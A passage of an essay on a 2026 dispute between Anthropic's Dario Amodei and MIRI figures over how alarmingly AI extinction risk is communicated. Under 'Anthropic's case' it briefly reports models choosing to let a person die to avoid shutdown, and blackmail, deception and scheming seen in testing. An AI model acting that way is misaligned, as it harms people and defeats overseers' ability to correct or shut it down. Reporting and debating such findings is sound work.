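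He thought the useful question was whether the risk is high enough to justify changing course, and that Amodei had avoided it by attacking a weaker position. Because Amodei named no one, nobody could defend themselves. Stewart considered "quasi-religious" a smear, and found it odd that Amodei warned of a backlash against worried people while helping to discredit them. He and Shapira also thought the essay did not sound as alarmed as its own claims warranted. Amodei expected enormously powerful AI within a few years and acknowledged that developers could not reliably control it. Stewart said Amodei could have made it much clearer that "the house is on fire."

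Stewart was right that MIRI doesn't consider extinction inevitable, since it campaigns for a way out. But Amodei also used the word for a narrower claim, that training powerful AI will inevitably make it seek power or deceive people. An author who gives humanity a 2% chance once somebody builds superintelligence comes close to believing that. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky had also opened "Death with Dignity" by calling it "obvious" that humanity would not solve alignment. Amodei's description fits that post better than the book. If he meant MIRI, his remark about a single narrow goal doesn't fit the book at all, because Yudkowsky and Soares write there that a mature AI's preferences would be complicated and almost impossible to predict.

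Later in 2026, Bensinger, also speaking for himself, made a broader charge against Anthropic in an argument with the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had defended the company by pointing out that Amodei publicly gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that one can always find an alarming quotation by looking for it. He proposed averaging Anthropic's statements, weighting each by how hard the company tries to make people see it, and asking whether an uninformed person would learn from the result how dangerous the situation is.

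Bensinger thought Anthropic failed badly. Amodei had given his 25% estimate on stage because an interviewer asked, and few people outside the field would know what "really badly" meant. Anthropic's front page had no banner warning the public and asking them to write to Congress. Bensinger quoted Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant", and thought this was indefensible from someone who expected powerful AI so soon. He thought the company's usual message was that AI has benefits and drawbacks and that responsible people are taking care of it.

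Bensinger quoted Greenblatt, who doubted that Anthropic had the technical problem under control and expected many of its alignment and security staff to doubt it too. Bensinger therefore saw a gap between the company's ordinary statements and the most frightening paragraphs of Amodei's essay, and another between those paragraphs and what well-informed people say when they speak freely. He wanted Anthropic to check even its tweets for any hint of business as usual, which he considered much more dangerous than an ordinary reputational risk.

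He accepted that Anthropic was more candid than OpenAI, but did not think that was the right standard. He argued that building something that endangers everyone is by default a terrible thing to do, and that anyone who does it has to raise the loudest possible alarm. He thought Anthropic's leaders could believe they might solve alignment and still tell people plainly what would happen if they failed, without calling the situation hopeless.

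Alexander had complained that MIRI was sabotaging everyone else's strategies to force people into its own. Bensinger asked how a few posts could do that, and why people regarded Amodei's criticism of MIRI as cooperative but MIRI's criticism of Amodei as a betrayal.

He weakened his own case by caricaturing Anthropic's position shortly before he accused its chief executive, Amodei, of doing the same to MIRI's. The argument had started with a post in which he sarcastically described the views of Amodei and several funders in terms they would never have accepted. He apologised for the confusion and called the post sloppy. He explained that milder conversations over the years had not produced the change he hoped for. Yudkowsky gave the same excuse for being impolite.

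### Anthropic's case

Anthropic has published a good deal of bad news about its own products, which makes it unlikely that the company is trying to hide the danger. Of the six kinds of evidence Yudkowsky and Soares offered for alien drives, two concern Claude models and a third is an experiment Anthropic designed. In that experiment, several companies' models chose to let a person die to avoid being shut down. Amodei mentions blackmail, deception and scheming in his essay, and says such behaviour has already occurred in Anthropic's models during testing.

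Bensinger could reply that technical reports reach few people. His test concerns only making sure that the public understands a finding, which is a different task from publishing it. But Amodei's essay was long and widely discussed, and he said he had written it to "jolt people awake".

Amodei uses measured language partly for political reasons and partly because of what he believes. He fears that extreme demands cause a backlash, and that rules can do economic damage or make a problem worse, especially when the technology changes quickly. He also thinks AI may advance more slowly than he expects, or some dangers may never appear. If he really holds those beliefs, softer wording reflects them accurately.

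His account of the backlash is plausible but hard to verify. Politicians may have turned against AI regulation because worried people sounded strange, but commercial interests and rivalry with China also gave them reasons to. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, published before his quarrel with Bensinger, observes that each side's theory of persuasion conveniently fits its temperament. Moderates believe caution preserves opportunities, while MIRI believes the public is tired of careful messaging. Both sides would probably talk the same way even if they were wrong about what persuades people.

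### Overconfident or understated

Each side accuses the other of misleading the public about the size of the danger. Amodei thinks people like MIRI make it sound more certain than the evidence allows, and Bensinger thinks Anthropic makes it sound smaller than its own leaders believe it is. Both can be right, because Amodei is comparing what the pessimists say with the evidence, while Bensinger is comparing what the company says with what its leaders and staff think. For example, a forecaster's sincere estimate of a 98% risk could be far too high, and a company could leave most of its customers thinking the risk is negligible even though its leaders believe, perhaps correctly, that it is 25%.

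Bensinger's charge therefore doesn't depend on MIRI's estimate, so even a lab researcher who considers MIRI badly overconfident could agree with it. It would also be easier to check than Amodei's charge, which is hard to settle for the same reasons that any forecast of extinction is hard to score. Someone could show a fair sample of Anthropic's most visible statements to people who know little about AI, ask them to guess how likely the company's staff think a catastrophe is, and compare the guesses with an anonymous survey of the staff.

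The two sides disagreed less later in 2026, at least about what to do. In January, Amodei wanted stronger evidence before supporting much more drastic action. In July he signed the employees' request for the means to slow AI down, and in September he called on companies to use them. He might say that the evidence had arrived, while MIRI might say that he should have spoken up sooner.

Some of Anthropic's staff had meanwhile become as blunt as anyone at MIRI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported the resignation of one of them, Jacob Coxon, a few days before Amodei's September essay.
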